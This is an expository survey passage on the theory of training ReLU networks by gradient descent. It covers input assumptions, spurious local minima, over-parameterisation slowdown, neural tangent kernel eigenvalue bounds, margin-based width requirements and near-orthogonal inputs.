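For a single neuron, the Gaussian assumption is much stronger than necessary. *When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?* (Du, Lee and Tian, 2017) requires only that the inputs that activate both the learned neuron w and the target neuron v span the input space whenever the angle between w and v is less than 180°. Formally, the matrix E[xxᵀ · 1{w·x > 0 and v·x > 0}] must be positive definite. Under this condition, if gradient descent starts with a lower loss than at w = 0 and converges, it converges to v. The axis-aligned inputs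 on which Yehudai and Shamir showed failure violate the condition. If one weight of w has the wrong sign, the only input along that axis does not activate w, so the matrix has a zero row.

To prove a rate, Du, Lee and Tian also assume bounds on the eigenvalues of this matrix and on how many inputs activate w but not v when the angle between w and v is small. Convergence is then exponential from any starting w with ‖w − v‖ < ‖v‖, but it is slow if the inputs concentrate in a few directions.

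They extend the argument to convolutional filters whose patches resemble one another. If all the patches are identical, the network reduces to a single neuron. The proof still holds when patches differ slightly, as long as few of them lie near the boundary where the target filter switches on or off. Brutzkus and Globerson instead assume that patches are independent, which is less realistic for images because neighbouring patches often look alike.

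Du, Lee and Tian also trained a filter on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with labels from a known target filter. Stochastic gradient descent reached almost zero loss but often found a different filter. The researchers believe the images lie close to a low-dimensional surface on which the two filters give the same outputs. If so, training on real data can reach zero error even when it is impossible to recover the target filter.

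Symmetry is another substitute for Gaussian inputs. Suppose x and −x are equally likely. Since σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and |v·x| is the same for x and −x, the absolute value contributes nothing to E[yx], which leaves

E[yx] = ½ E[xxᵀ] v.

Ordinary linear regression on data from one target neuron therefore returns v/2, provided the inputs span all directions. With several target neurons, it returns half the sum of their weight vectors, so recovering each vector requires further averages. *Learning Two-layer Neural Networks with Symmetric Inputs* (Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2018) develops such a method.

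The averages used in tensor initialisation can be generalised to other inputs with a known density p by replacing x with the score function S(x) = −∇ log p(x), which equals x for a standard Gaussian. If p is smooth and decays fast enough, integration by parts gives E[yS(x)] = E[∇y(x)], where y(x) is the target function. For one ReLU neuron, this equals v times the probability that the target neuron is on, so the average gives the direction of v. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) combines score functions with tensor decomposition. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (Gao, Makkuva and colleagues, 2018) uses them to design a different training loss. Both approaches allow many more distributions, but they require the score function, which is hard to estimate in high dimension, and neither covers ordinary gradient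 descent on the squared loss.

Proofs for very wide networks use the randomness of the inputs only to show that they are well separated, which gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix.

### Bad local minima with ideal inputs

Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that the expected loss can have local minima that are not global even when the inputs are Gaussian. Their target is a sum of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the trained network has the same form and width. Such minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. If the target vectors are instead random Gaussian vectors, such minima exist with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially in the dimension.

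The proof is computer-assisted. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, and kept the end points where the loss was clearly positive. They then verified, with guaranteed numerical precision, that the loss curved upwards in every direction at these points. If the gradient is small enough compared with the curvature, and the curvature changes slowly enough, a Taylor expansion shows that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. For k = 6, the sphere has a radius of about 10⁻⁷ and the loss at the minimum is about 0.025.

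At this minimum, five of the six neurons each lie close to a different target neuron but also lean towards the sixth target, and the remaining neuron points mostly away from that target. Gradient descent has failed to recover the target network, but the network it found still predicts fairly well. The best constant prediction has a loss of about 1.02, roughly 40 times the loss at this minimum.

Such minima are easy to reach. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of target size and width.

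| Target neurons | Trained neurons | Runs that ended at a bad local minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 34.6% |
| 15 | 15 | 80.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 94% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 16 | 10.1% |
| 19 | 20 | 49.1% |

Experiments with at least two extra neurons found no bad minima, although they covered only networks with up to 20 neurons. A good input distribution is therefore not enough for networks of the same width as the target, and a general proof of recovery needs extra neurons or a special initialization. Lower bounds for Gaussian inputs rule out an efficient guarantee that covers every large target network.

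### How extra neurons slow convergence

Extra neurons can also make training much slower. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, train two or more ReLU neurons to match one target neuron, with Gaussian inputs. They prove that, with high probability, gradient descent from a small random start drives the expected loss to zero, and that the loss is at most a constant times T⁻³ after T steps. For gradient flow, they prove a lower bound of the same order in time. With one trained neuron, the loss decays exponentially.

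A calculation with two neurons shows where the power of three comes from. Suppose w₁ = v/2 + z and w₂ = v/2 − z, where z is small and perpendicular to v. The weight vectors add up to v, so the output is correct when both neurons are on or both are off, and wrong only when exactly one is on. The share of such inputs is proportional to ‖z‖, and the squared error on them is proportional to ‖z‖², so the expected loss is proportional to ‖z‖³. Its slope is proportional to ‖z‖², so under gradient flow ‖z‖ shrinks at a rate proportional to ‖z‖² and is eventually proportional to 1/t. The loss then falls as 1/t³. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes nine times as long as training has already run, whereas one neuron close to the target needs only about 7 more units of time.

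The PL inequality, which would require the gradient norm to be at least a constant times the square root of the loss, fails here. Xu and Du can prove only a lower bound proportional to the loss to the power ⅔, which is much smaller when the loss is small. This slowdown is a property of the expected loss. On a finite data set, the two neurons above fit every label once no training input falls in the narrow region where only one of them is on.

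### Two target neurons

With Gaussian inputs, gradient flow recovers a two-neuron target from all starting points except a set of volume zero, if the angle between the target neurons is at most 90°. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the target σ(v₁·x) + σ(v₂·x), where v₁ and v₂ have length 1, and a trained network of the same form. It also shows that every stationary point of the expected loss at which both trained weight vectors are non-zero is either the target, up to swapping the neurons, or a saddle from which the loss curves downwards in some direction. The convergence theorem settles a conjecture by Tian for these angles, but it gives no rate and does not cover finite samples or finite steps.

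Li and colleagues also describe training from small initial weights. While the weights are small, the two trained neurons hardly affect each other, and both turn towards the direction halfway between v₁ and v₂. They grow in that direction until together they act like the best single neuron. Training then stalls near a saddle before the neurons separate and move towards different targets. For perpendicular targets, the loss falls from 0.66 at zero weights to about 0.09 at the saddle.

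The length of the stall depends on how far apart the neurons start along the direction v₁ − v₂. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with a sufficiently small standard deviation s and the targets are perpendicular, Li and colleagues' formula gives an escape time of about 0.68 ln(1/s) + 0.5 ln d, up to a bounded error. The result holds with constant probability, because it requires the neurons to start on opposite sides of the halfway direction, among other conditions. In their simulations from random starts, the escape time also grew roughly linearly with ln d, while the time from escape to convergence hardly changed.

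### Training both layers

Most of the results so far cover training only the hidden layer, with the output weights fixed. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) train both layers on a finite sample that they reuse at every step. The target is a linear function u·x, which two ReLU neurons can represent exactly, since u·x = σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x). The trained network is a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x).

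Even this simple target creates infinitely many bad stationary points. Suppose a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1, w₁ = 2u and w₂ = u. The network then outputs σ(2u·x) − σ(u·x) = σ(u·x), which is correct if u·x > 0. All the error comes from inputs with u·x < 0, where both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero. These points are saddles, but the loss has no negative curvature there, so a proof cannot rely on curvature to push the weights away.

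Tinaz and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids these saddles when the inputs are Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and the sample size is at least a constant times d. They also assume that the initial weights are random and moderately small, the step size is small enough, and the output weights start with opposite signs. Under these conditions, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially in d, the products |a₁|w₁ and |a₂|w₂ converge to u and −u, exponentially fast after an initial period.

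During the initial period, the hidden neurons turn towards u and −u, and then the weights in both layers grow. The constant in the PL inequality for the expected loss is proportional to the smaller of a₁² and a₂², so the loss falls quickly once both output weights are large enough. To apply this argument to the sample, Tinaz and colleagues bound the difference between the sample gradient and the expected gradient along the whole path. Their bound shrinks as the weights approach the target, so recovery is exact, whereas the bound by Zhang and colleagues leaves a residual error.

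The condition on the signs is essential for two neurons. In experiments with random signs, training got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. With more than two neurons, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the output weights are less likely to all start with the same sign, and gradient descent typically reached zero loss. The sum of aⱼwⱼ over the neurons with positive output weights was then u, and the sum of |aⱼ|wⱼ over the others was −u, though the individual neurons no longer matched u or −u.

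## How far apart must inputs be in proofs for very wide ReLU networks?

Any positive distance is enough if the network is wide enough. When no two inputs are parallel, gradient descent drives the training error of a sufficiently wide ReLU network to zero, whatever the labels. The distance between the inputs affects the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, which in turn affects how wide the network must be and how long training takes.

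### How the residuals shrink

As before, r is the vector of residuals, and H = JJᵀ is the Gram matrix of the parameter gradients J. Under gradient flow the weights follow dθ/dt = −Jᵀr, so by the chain rule

dr/dt = −H(t) r.

This equation holds at every width, but H changes as the weights move. If H were constant, the component of r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ would decay as e^(−μt), and the smallest eigenvalue would give the slowest rate.

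In the setup of Du and colleagues, which trains only the input weights and fixes the output weights at random signs, each entry of H is

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the share of neurons that are on for both xᵢ and xⱼ).

With Gaussian initial weights and unit-length inputs at angle θ, this share approaches (π − θ)/(2π) as the width grows. So in the infinite-width limit, the entries of H are (π − θ) cos θ/(2π), and they stay constant during training. From here on, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of this limiting matrix. The diagonal entries are all ½, so the eigenvalues average ½ and λ is at most ½.

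### Two nearby inputs

For two unit-length inputs at angle θ, the limiting matrix has ½ on the diagonal and c = cos θ (π − θ)/(2π) off it. Its eigenvalues are ½ + c and ½ − c, so

λ = ½ − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π),

which is about θ/(2π) when θ is small. At θ = 0.1 the eigenvalues are 0.982 and 0.018. The larger one governs the average of the two residuals, and the smaller one governs their difference. Reducing the average by a factor of 1,000 takes about 7 units of time, while reducing the difference by the same factor takes about 377. The network quickly learns what the two labels have in common and only slowly learns to tell the inputs apart.

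Most of λ comes from neurons that are on for one input and off for the other. They make up a share θ/π of all neurons, about 3% here, and contribute θ/(2π) ≈ 0.016. The remaining 0.002 comes from neurons that are on for both inputs, whose gradients differ only because the inputs differ.

This example also gives an upper bound for larger data sets, because adding inputs cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue λ. If the closest pair of inputs is at a small angle θ, λ is at most about θ/(2π).

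### Why non-parallel inputs are enough

Du and colleagues prove that λ > 0 whenever no two inputs are parallel. They assign to each input x a function of the weight vector w,

φₓ(w) = x if w·x ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise,

which is the gradient of a neuron's output with respect to its input weights. The limiting matrix contains the inner products of these functions, averaged over Gaussian w. It is singular only if some combination α₁φ₁ + … + αₙφₙ, with coefficients that are not all zero, vanishes for almost every w.

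The function φᵢ jumps by xᵢ when w crosses the hyperplane w·xᵢ = 0. If no two inputs are parallel, these hyperplanes are all different, so some point on the i-th hyperplane lies on none of the others. Near that point all the other functions are constant, so crossing the i-th hyperplane there changes the combination Σⱼ αⱼφⱼ by αᵢxᵢ. Since the combination is zero on both sides, αᵢ must be zero for every i.

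The jump in the ReLU's slope, which breaks the descent lemma, is what makes this argument work.

### Opposite inputs

Inputs x and −x are parallel and share a hyperplane, so the argument above fails for them. A single opposite pair does no harm. No neuron is on for both inputs, so the off-diagonal entry is zero and both eigenvalues are ½. Several pairs can do harm, because for almost every w

φₓ(w) − φ₋ₓ(w) = x,

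which does not depend on w. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie in one plane, they are linearly dependent, so c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ = 0 for some coefficients that are not all zero. Weighting the three differences by the same coefficients gives zero for almost every w. Three opposite pairs in one plane therefore make the matrix singular, even though all six inputs are distinct. In d dimensions, any d + 1 opposite pairs do the same.

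Suppose the six inputs are the corners of a regular hexagon centred at the origin, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1 around it. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(x) − f(−x) = v·x for some vector v. The network's outputs at the six corners, added with alternating signs, therefore sum to zero. This means the output vector is perpendicular to the label vector, so for any width and training method the loss is at least ½ × 6 = 3, the same as for a network that outputs only zeros.

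Inputs that are nearly opposite in this arrangement make λ small instead of zero, so the definition of δ-separated inputs also requires ‖xᵢ + xⱼ‖ ≥ δ. A bias term removes the problem because if every input has length 1 and a last coordinate of 1/√2, the inner product of two inputs is never negative, and no two are more than 90° apart.

### Why the matrix stays close to its limit

A finite network's matrix starts near the infinite-width matrix, but training changes the network's activation pattern. Du and colleagues show that a wide enough network fits the data before the pattern changes much. They assume unit-length inputs and bounded labels, and they allow a failure probability of p.

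1. Each entry of the initial matrix H(0) is an average over m independent neurons, so it differs from its limit by about 1/√m. With n² entries, a width of order n²/λ², up to logarithms, makes the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) at least ¾λ.

2. Suppose no neuron has moved by more than R. As the section on what goes wrong with ReLU explained, a neuron can then have switched on or off for a given input with probability at most about 0.8R. Each entry of H involves two inputs, so it changes by at most 1.6R on average. Adding up all n² entries, the matrix changes by at most 1.6n²R/p with probability at least 1 − p. If R is a small enough multiple of pλ/n², the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ.

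3. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ, ‖r‖ decays at least as fast as e^(−λt/2). A neuron's speed is at most √(n/m)‖r‖, so the total distance it moves is at most 2√(n/m)‖r(0)‖/λ. Since ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n, this distance is of order n/(λ√m).

The second step assumes that the weights stay close to their initial values, and the third step derives this from the second step's eigenvalue bound. The reasoning isn't circular if the distance in the third step is smaller than R. If any neuron ever moved by R, there would be a first moment when one did. The eigenvalue bound would have held until then, so by the third step that neuron would have moved less than R, which is a contradiction.

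The comparison requires n/(λ√m) to be smaller than a constant times pλ/n², which holds for fixed p when the width m is at least of order n⁶/λ⁴. The full theorem requires n⁶/(λ⁴p³) because the bound on ‖r(0)‖ also depends on p. The squared error ‖r‖² then decays at least as fast as e^(−λt), so the training error converges to zero for arbitrary labels. The same width suffices for gradient descent with a step size η of order λ/n², and each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ/2. Training both layers under gradient flow increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

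Even with the best possible λ of ½, the required width for 1,000 examples is n⁶/λ⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹⁹, before constants. Reducing the angle between two inputs from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies 1/λ⁴ by more than 10,000. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof short, and they expected others to reduce the width. In their experiments with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and their weights moved less, consistent with the proof.

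### Deep networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, prove a similar result for ReLU networks with any number of layers L. Their inputs have length 1, a last coordinate of 1/√2, and pairwise distances of at least δ. If the width is at least a certain polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, gradient descent from random Gaussian weights reduces the training loss to ε in a number of steps of order

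(a polynomial in n and L) × log(1/ε)/δ².

The result is again zero training error, and it does not depend on the input dimension. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to optimise the polynomials. They extended the theorem to stochastic gradient descent, convolutional networks and residual networks, in which connections skip over layers.

The proof first shows that, with random weights, each input's vector of hidden activations keeps a length close to 1 in every layer, and two inputs that start δ apart stay at least a constant times δ apart. It then bounds how much training changes the activation pattern. If each layer's weight matrix changes by at most ω, measured by how far the change can stretch a unit vector, then at most about mω^(2/3)L neurons per layer switch on or off for a given input.

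The proof then establishes a PL inequality. For a fixed number of outputs, the squared gradient in a region around the initial weights is at least a constant times δm/n² times the loss. This bound could fail if the contributions of different examples cancelled, but the separation of the inputs rules this out by a quantitative version of the hyperplane argument. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal, 2019) describes the argument by splitting a neuron's random initial weights into a large part and a small part. With reasonable probability, the large part puts the neuron close to switching for one input but not for any of the others. The small part then randomly determines whether that input contributes, while the other contributions stay fixed, so the sum is unlikely to be close to zero.

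The loss has no Lipschitz gradient, so the descent lemma does not apply. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead prove an inequality with an extra error term proportional to the step length times the square root of the loss. This term matters less as the network gets wider.

### How large is the smallest eigenvalue?

The theorem that λ > 0 does not say how large λ is, and a width proportional to 1/λ⁴ is of little use without a lower bound. One way to get such a bound is to expand the limiting matrix in powers of the inner products ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ. Each entry equals

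ρ/4 + ρ arcsin(ρ)/(2π) = ρ/4 + (ρ² + ρ⁴/6 + 3ρ⁶/40 + …)/(2π).

All the coefficients are positive, and for every k the matrix with entries ρᵏ has no negative eigenvalues. The terms therefore can't cancel each other, so any group of them gives a lower bound on λ. The high powers are the useful ones because the matrix approaches the identity as k grows, with its diagonal entries staying at 1 and the others shrinking towards 0.

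For δ-separated inputs |ρ| ≤ 1 − δ²/2 for every pair, so ρ²ᵏ is below 1/(2n) once k exceeds ln(2n)/δ². From that power on, each matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of at least ½. The coefficient of ρ²ᵏ is about 0.045/k^1.5, and adding up the coefficients from that power on gives a lower bound of about

λ ≥ 0.045 δ/√ln(2n).

Unless the closest pair is nearly opposite, it limits λ to about δ/(2π) ≈ 0.16δ, so λ is proportional to δ up to a slowly growing factor. The coefficients decay slowly because the ReLU's slope has a jump.

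For random inputs in high dimension, a low power is enough. With 10,000 points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a typical |ρ| is about 0.03, so the off-diagonal entries in each row of the fourth-power matrix sum to only about 0.03. The fourth and higher powers alone then give λ ≥ 0.09 or so. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021) use this idea for deep networks in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They assume that the inputs are independent draws from a distribution under which every Lipschitz function of the input stays close to its average, as it does for Gaussian inputs. For inputs scaled to length about 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width matrix then stays above a positive constant, provided n grows no faster than a polynomial in the dimension. At finite width, the smallest eigenvalue of the initial matrix stays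 large if one layer, anywhere in the network, has about n neurons, and the other layers can be much narrower. This result applies to the initial weights and doesn't by itself prove that training converges.

The published bounds for fixed inputs differ mainly in how they depend on n and the dimension d. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, quote a bound of δ/(100n²) from Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. Panigrahi and colleagues replace the factor 1/n² by a power of log n, but their bound has a slightly worse dependence on δ. They measure separation by the sine of the angle between two inputs, so their condition also excludes nearly opposite pairs. Karhadkar and colleagues prove a bound that depends on d instead of n.

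| Source | Inputs | Lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | δ-separated | δ/(100n²) | Infinite |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Unit length, sine of every angle at least δ | Order δ^1.5/(log n)^1.5 | Order n⁴/δ³ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | δ-separated, d ≥ 3 | Order δ²/d³ | Order nd³/δ² |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random, n at most polynomial in d | Constant | One layer of order n |

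*The widths, and the bound by Karhadkar and colleagues, omit logarithmic factors.*

Panigrahi and colleagues found that the separation δ was at least 0.1 in a random subset of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after they rescaled the images and added a constant coordinate. For this subset, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's lower bound on λ is 10⁻¹¹, whereas the power series gives about 0.0014. In the formula n⁶/λ⁴, the smaller bound makes the required width more than 10³² times larger. The images are separated enough for the theorem, but it still doesn't apply in practice because both widths are far larger than any real network's.

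Karhadkar and colleagues include the gradients of both layers in their matrix and also prove that its smallest eigenvalue is at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs. For n inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, their lower bound is of order n^(−4/(d−1)) and their upper bound is of order n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. The eigenvalue therefore stays roughly constant as n grows only if d grows at least as fast as log n.

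### Margins instead of eigenvalues

A positive λ means that the network can fit every possible set of labels. A classifier has to fit only one set, and only the signs of its outputs matter. If two identical inputs have the same label, for example, λ is zero but the duplicate does no harm. Ji and Telgarsky therefore replace the eigenvalue with a margin. For labels yᵢ = ±1 and unit-length inputs, they assume that there is a function v, which assigns to each weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1, such that

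yᵢ E[v(w)·xᵢ 1{w·xᵢ > 0}] ≥ γ for every i,

where the average is over Gaussian w. In other words, there is a way to move the neurons a little that pushes every output towards its correct sign by at least a fixed amount.

They train a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))), and prove that the average training loss over the first T steps is at most ε if T is of order 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithms. With probability at least 1 − 3p, this holds for any width above

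65,536 (√(2 ln(4n/p)) + ln(4/ε))²/γ⁸.

The required width grows only logarithmically with n and 1/ε. This differs slightly from reaching zero training error at a fixed width, since a smaller ε requires a wider network. But once the average training loss is below ln 2/n, the network classifies every training example correctly.

The proof compares the current weights with a reference point near the initial weights, at which the linearised network classifies all examples with a small loss. Whenever the current loss is more than twice the loss at the reference point, a gradient step brings the weights closer to that point. This argument does not require the whole Gram matrix to stay stable. Each training example adds only one condition on the random initial weights, so the dependence on n is logarithmic.

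How much this helps depends on γ. If the classes are linearly separable with margin γ₀, then γ is at least γ₀/2. Ji and Telgarsky also study a harder case, noisy 2-XOR data. The first two coordinates of each input are proportional to (±1, 0), with label 1, or to (0, ±1), with label −1, and the remaining coordinates are random noise. No linear classifier can solve this task, but γ is still at least 1/(60d). Since there are 2ᵈ possible inputs, γ can shrink as slowly as 1/log n.

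For random labels, by contrast, γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, and the required width then grows at least as n⁴. In the worst case for δ-separated inputs, Ji and Telgarsky's bounds guarantee only γ ≥ δ/(100n³), which gives a width of order n²⁴/δ⁸, far larger than in the result of Du and colleagues. A margin condition is therefore useful when the labels are related to the inputs in a simple way, but it is an assumption about the inputs and labels together rather than the inputs alone.

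The constants are large even with a good margin. With n = 10,000, p = ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a width of about 9 × 10¹⁴. Using 100 times as many examples with the same margin would increase this width by only 14%.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to deep networks, with a margin γ that uses the gradients of all L layers at the initial weights. Up to logarithms, a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ guarantees an average training loss of order 1/(γ²T) after T steps. If the width is larger by a further factor of n³d, the expected loss on new data is at most of order L⁶/(γ²n). This dependence on n and γ is the best possible up to logarithms. Earlier bounds with the same dependence for deep networks required smooth activations and grew exponentially with depth. In experiments on the noisy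 2-XOR data, a two-layer network with 128 neurons had a test error close to 0.15d²/n, the scaling that the theorem predicts for much wider networks.

### Narrower networks for random inputs

For regression with arbitrary labels, random inputs allow much smaller widths than n⁶. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) assumes that inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and that n is much larger than d but at most polynomial in d. If only the input weights are trained, gradient descent converges to zero training error when the width exceeds both n and (n/d)⁴ by more than logarithmic factors. The labels must not be too large and must lie outside a set of volume zero, but they can otherwise depend in any way on the inputs and initial weights.

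For n = 10,000 examples in d = 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound by Du and colleagues requires 10²⁴ neurons. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound requires n⁴/d³ = 10⁷, and Razborov's later bound requires 10⁴. Fitting arbitrary labels requires at least about n/d = 10 neurons, since the network needs as many trained weights as examples.

Each of the two width conditions prevents one way the activation pattern could change too much. A width above (n/d)⁴ prevents many neurons from switching across the whole data set, and a width above n prevents a smaller number from all switching on the same small group of inputs. To show this, Razborov uses the fact that every subset of random inputs is well spread out, not only the data set as a whole. The argument therefore relies on more than the distance between the two closest inputs.

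The theorem also covers training both layers, with a different step size for each. If the step sizes are equal and small enough, the same width conditions suffice.

### Does the lazy regime describe ordinary training?

All these convergence proofs work in the lazy regime, where each neuron's weights barely move. The output can still change enough to fit the data because it is a sum of m terms scaled by 1/√m. If every neuron moves by c/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by order c, however large m is. The standard objection is that such a network only reweights the features provided by its random initial weights, whereas much of the success of neural networks seems to come from learning useful new ones.

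The objection is largely right about what the theorems explain. They show why gradient descent can fit even random labels, but not why the fitted network should predict well. Relying on fixed features can also require more data. Ji and Telgarsky cite a lower bound showing that, on the noisy 2-XOR task, any classifier using the fixed features of an infinitely wide network needs on the order of d² examples, and their own result matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

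Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice weights often move further than their theory allows. They looked at the loss near the weights that stochastic gradient descent visited while training standard image classifiers, and found that the gradient was still large and following it lowered the loss. The two properties they prove near the initial weights thus seemed to hold further away too, at least in the directions they plotted.

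The link between the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) and the decay of the loss also holds outside the lazy regime. The lazy regime is just where it is easiest to prove that the eigenvalue stays above a positive constant.

Razborov considers the criticism partly justified but replies that, for regression, the evidence of convergence outside the lazy regime is fragmentary or empirical, and that mathematicians usually approach hard problems through simpler cases. Razborov's experiments suggest that the eigenvalue behaves well far beyond what the proofs cover. With 100-dimensional random inputs and random labels, networks of 100 to 1,000 neurons reached almost zero error in every run on 100 to 1,000 examples, although a few of the larger cases needed a smaller step size. The runs with 100 neurons and 1,000 examples violate both of the theorem's conditions on the width. Razborov attributes much of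 the gap to the way the proofs bound the movement of the weights. They add up the lengths of all the steps as if every step went in the same direction, and so greatly overestimate how far the weights end up from their starting point.

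## Can a small ReLU network be trained when inputs are nearly orthogonal?

If n training inputs are nearly orthogonal, gradient flow drives the training error of a ReLU network with about log n neurons to zero for any non-zero labels. The proof lets the weights move far from their initial values, so it also applies outside the lazy regime. It requires a very high input dimension, of order n² for random inputs. When inputs are strongly correlated, training from small initial weights can fail at every width, even with three examples.

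### A guarantee for log n neurons

Dana and colleagues train both layers by gradient flow on the squared loss, averaged over the examples, with the network's output scaled by 1/m. The labels must be non-zero, and the inputs must meet the near-orthogonality condition from the opening section. This condition requires ‖XᵀX − D‖, which measures the inner products between different inputs, to be below (min ‖xᵢ‖²/√n) · (min |yᵢ| / max |yᵢ|). For 1,000 unit-length inputs with labels ±1, the limit is 0.032. If the smallest label is 0.01 in absolute value and the largest is still 1, the limit falls to 0.00032.

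The random initial weights must also satisfy |aⱼ| ≥ ‖wⱼ‖ for every neuron, meaning that its output weight is at least as large in magnitude as its input weight vector. PyTorch's default initialisation does not satisfy this condition.

Under these conditions, a network of width at least 4 ln(n/ε) converges to zero training error with probability at least 1 − ε over the initial weights. The loss decays exponentially, at a long-run average rate of at least C/n, where C depends only on the sizes of the inputs and labels. The factor 1/n comes from averaging the loss over the examples. With the summed loss that Du and colleagues use, the rate would not depend on n.

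A perfect fit exists for such data. Nearly orthogonal inputs are linearly independent, so a linear function can fit any labels, and two ReLU neurons can represent any linear function. The theorem also shows that gradient flow does not get stuck before reaching a perfect fit.

### Why no input loses its last neuron

The proof first shows that the loss keeps falling as long as every input has an active neuron. Near-orthogonality prevents the contributions of different examples to a neuron's gradient from cancelling. The relative rate at which the loss falls, −(dL/dt)/L, is therefore at least

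(2/n) (min ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖XᵀX − D‖) · minᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ² 1{wⱼ·xᵢ > 0}.

This is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality along the training path, and its constant is positive if each input has an active neuron with a non-zero output weight.

Under gradient flow, an output weight aⱼ cannot change sign if |aⱼ| starts larger than ‖wⱼ‖. Because σ(z) = zσ′(z) for the ReLU, aⱼ² and ‖wⱼ‖² change at the same rate, so aⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² stays constant. This constant is positive, so aⱼ can never reach zero.

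Next, call a neuron suitable for an input if it is on for that input and its output weight has the same sign as the label. Suppose yᵢ > 0 and only one suitable neuron is left, with wⱼ·xᵢ about to reach zero. The other active neurons all have negative output weights, so the network's output on xᵢ is close to zero or negative, and rᵢ is close to −yᵢ or below it. The example therefore pushes wⱼ·xᵢ up at a rate of about aⱼyᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/n or more. The other examples can push it down at a rate of at most

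(aⱼ/n) ‖XᵀX − D‖ ‖r‖.

If ‖r‖ ≤ √n max |yᵢ|, the near-orthogonality condition makes this smaller than aⱼ min ‖xᵢ‖² min |yᵢ|/n, so the upward push is larger. An input that starts with a suitable neuron therefore always has one, though which neuron it is may change.

Dana and colleagues state the theorem for any initialisation scale, but this comparison requires the root mean square of the initial residuals to be no larger than the largest label. This is easy to arrange in high dimension because random weights of moderate size give outputs close to zero. Very large initial outputs would require a stricter condition on the inputs.

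Without dominant output weights, training can fail even on two orthogonal inputs. Dana and colleagues give an example with two neurons that are both active on both inputs and have tiny output weights. One label is large and positive, and the other is negative and smaller in magnitude. The large label makes both output weights positive. Training on the negative label can then only lower both neurons' responses to its input until they switch off, after which that input has no gradient.

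### Where the logarithm comes from

A random neuron is on for a given input with probability ½, and its output weight has the right sign with probability ½. The two events are independent, so the neuron is suitable with probability ¼. All m neurons are unsuitable for that input with probability (¾)ᵐ, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the n inputs is at most

n(¾)ᵐ.

This is at most ε once m ≥ ln(n/ε)/ln(4/3) ≈ 3.5 ln(n/ε), and the 4 in the theorem is this 3.5 rounded up. For ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 47 neurons for 1,000 examples and 74 for a million. The proofs for very wide networks require widths polynomial in n.

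For exactly orthogonal inputs, a width of order log n is also necessary. While neuron j is on for xᵢ, the product wⱼ·xᵢ changes at rate −aⱼrᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/n. When it is off, the product stays fixed, so the neuron can never switch on for that input. An input without a suitable neuron at the start therefore never gets an output of the right sign, and the loss stays at or above yᵢ²/(2n).

### Random inputs and the required dimension

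So far, only the initial weights have been random. Now suppose the inputs are also random and independent, with mean zero, covariance I/d and light tails, and that the labels are bounded and stay away from zero. Then ‖XᵀX − I‖ is of order √(n/d) with high probability. The near-orthogonality condition requires this norm to be below a constant times 1/√n, so d must be at least of order n².

The condition is stronger than necessary. Dana and colleagues extend the proof to 2d inputs in d dimensions, made up of d orthogonal inputs and their opposites. The extension works because no neuron is active for both x and −x. It fails if the pairs are only nearly opposite, and the researchers consider this a weakness of the method.

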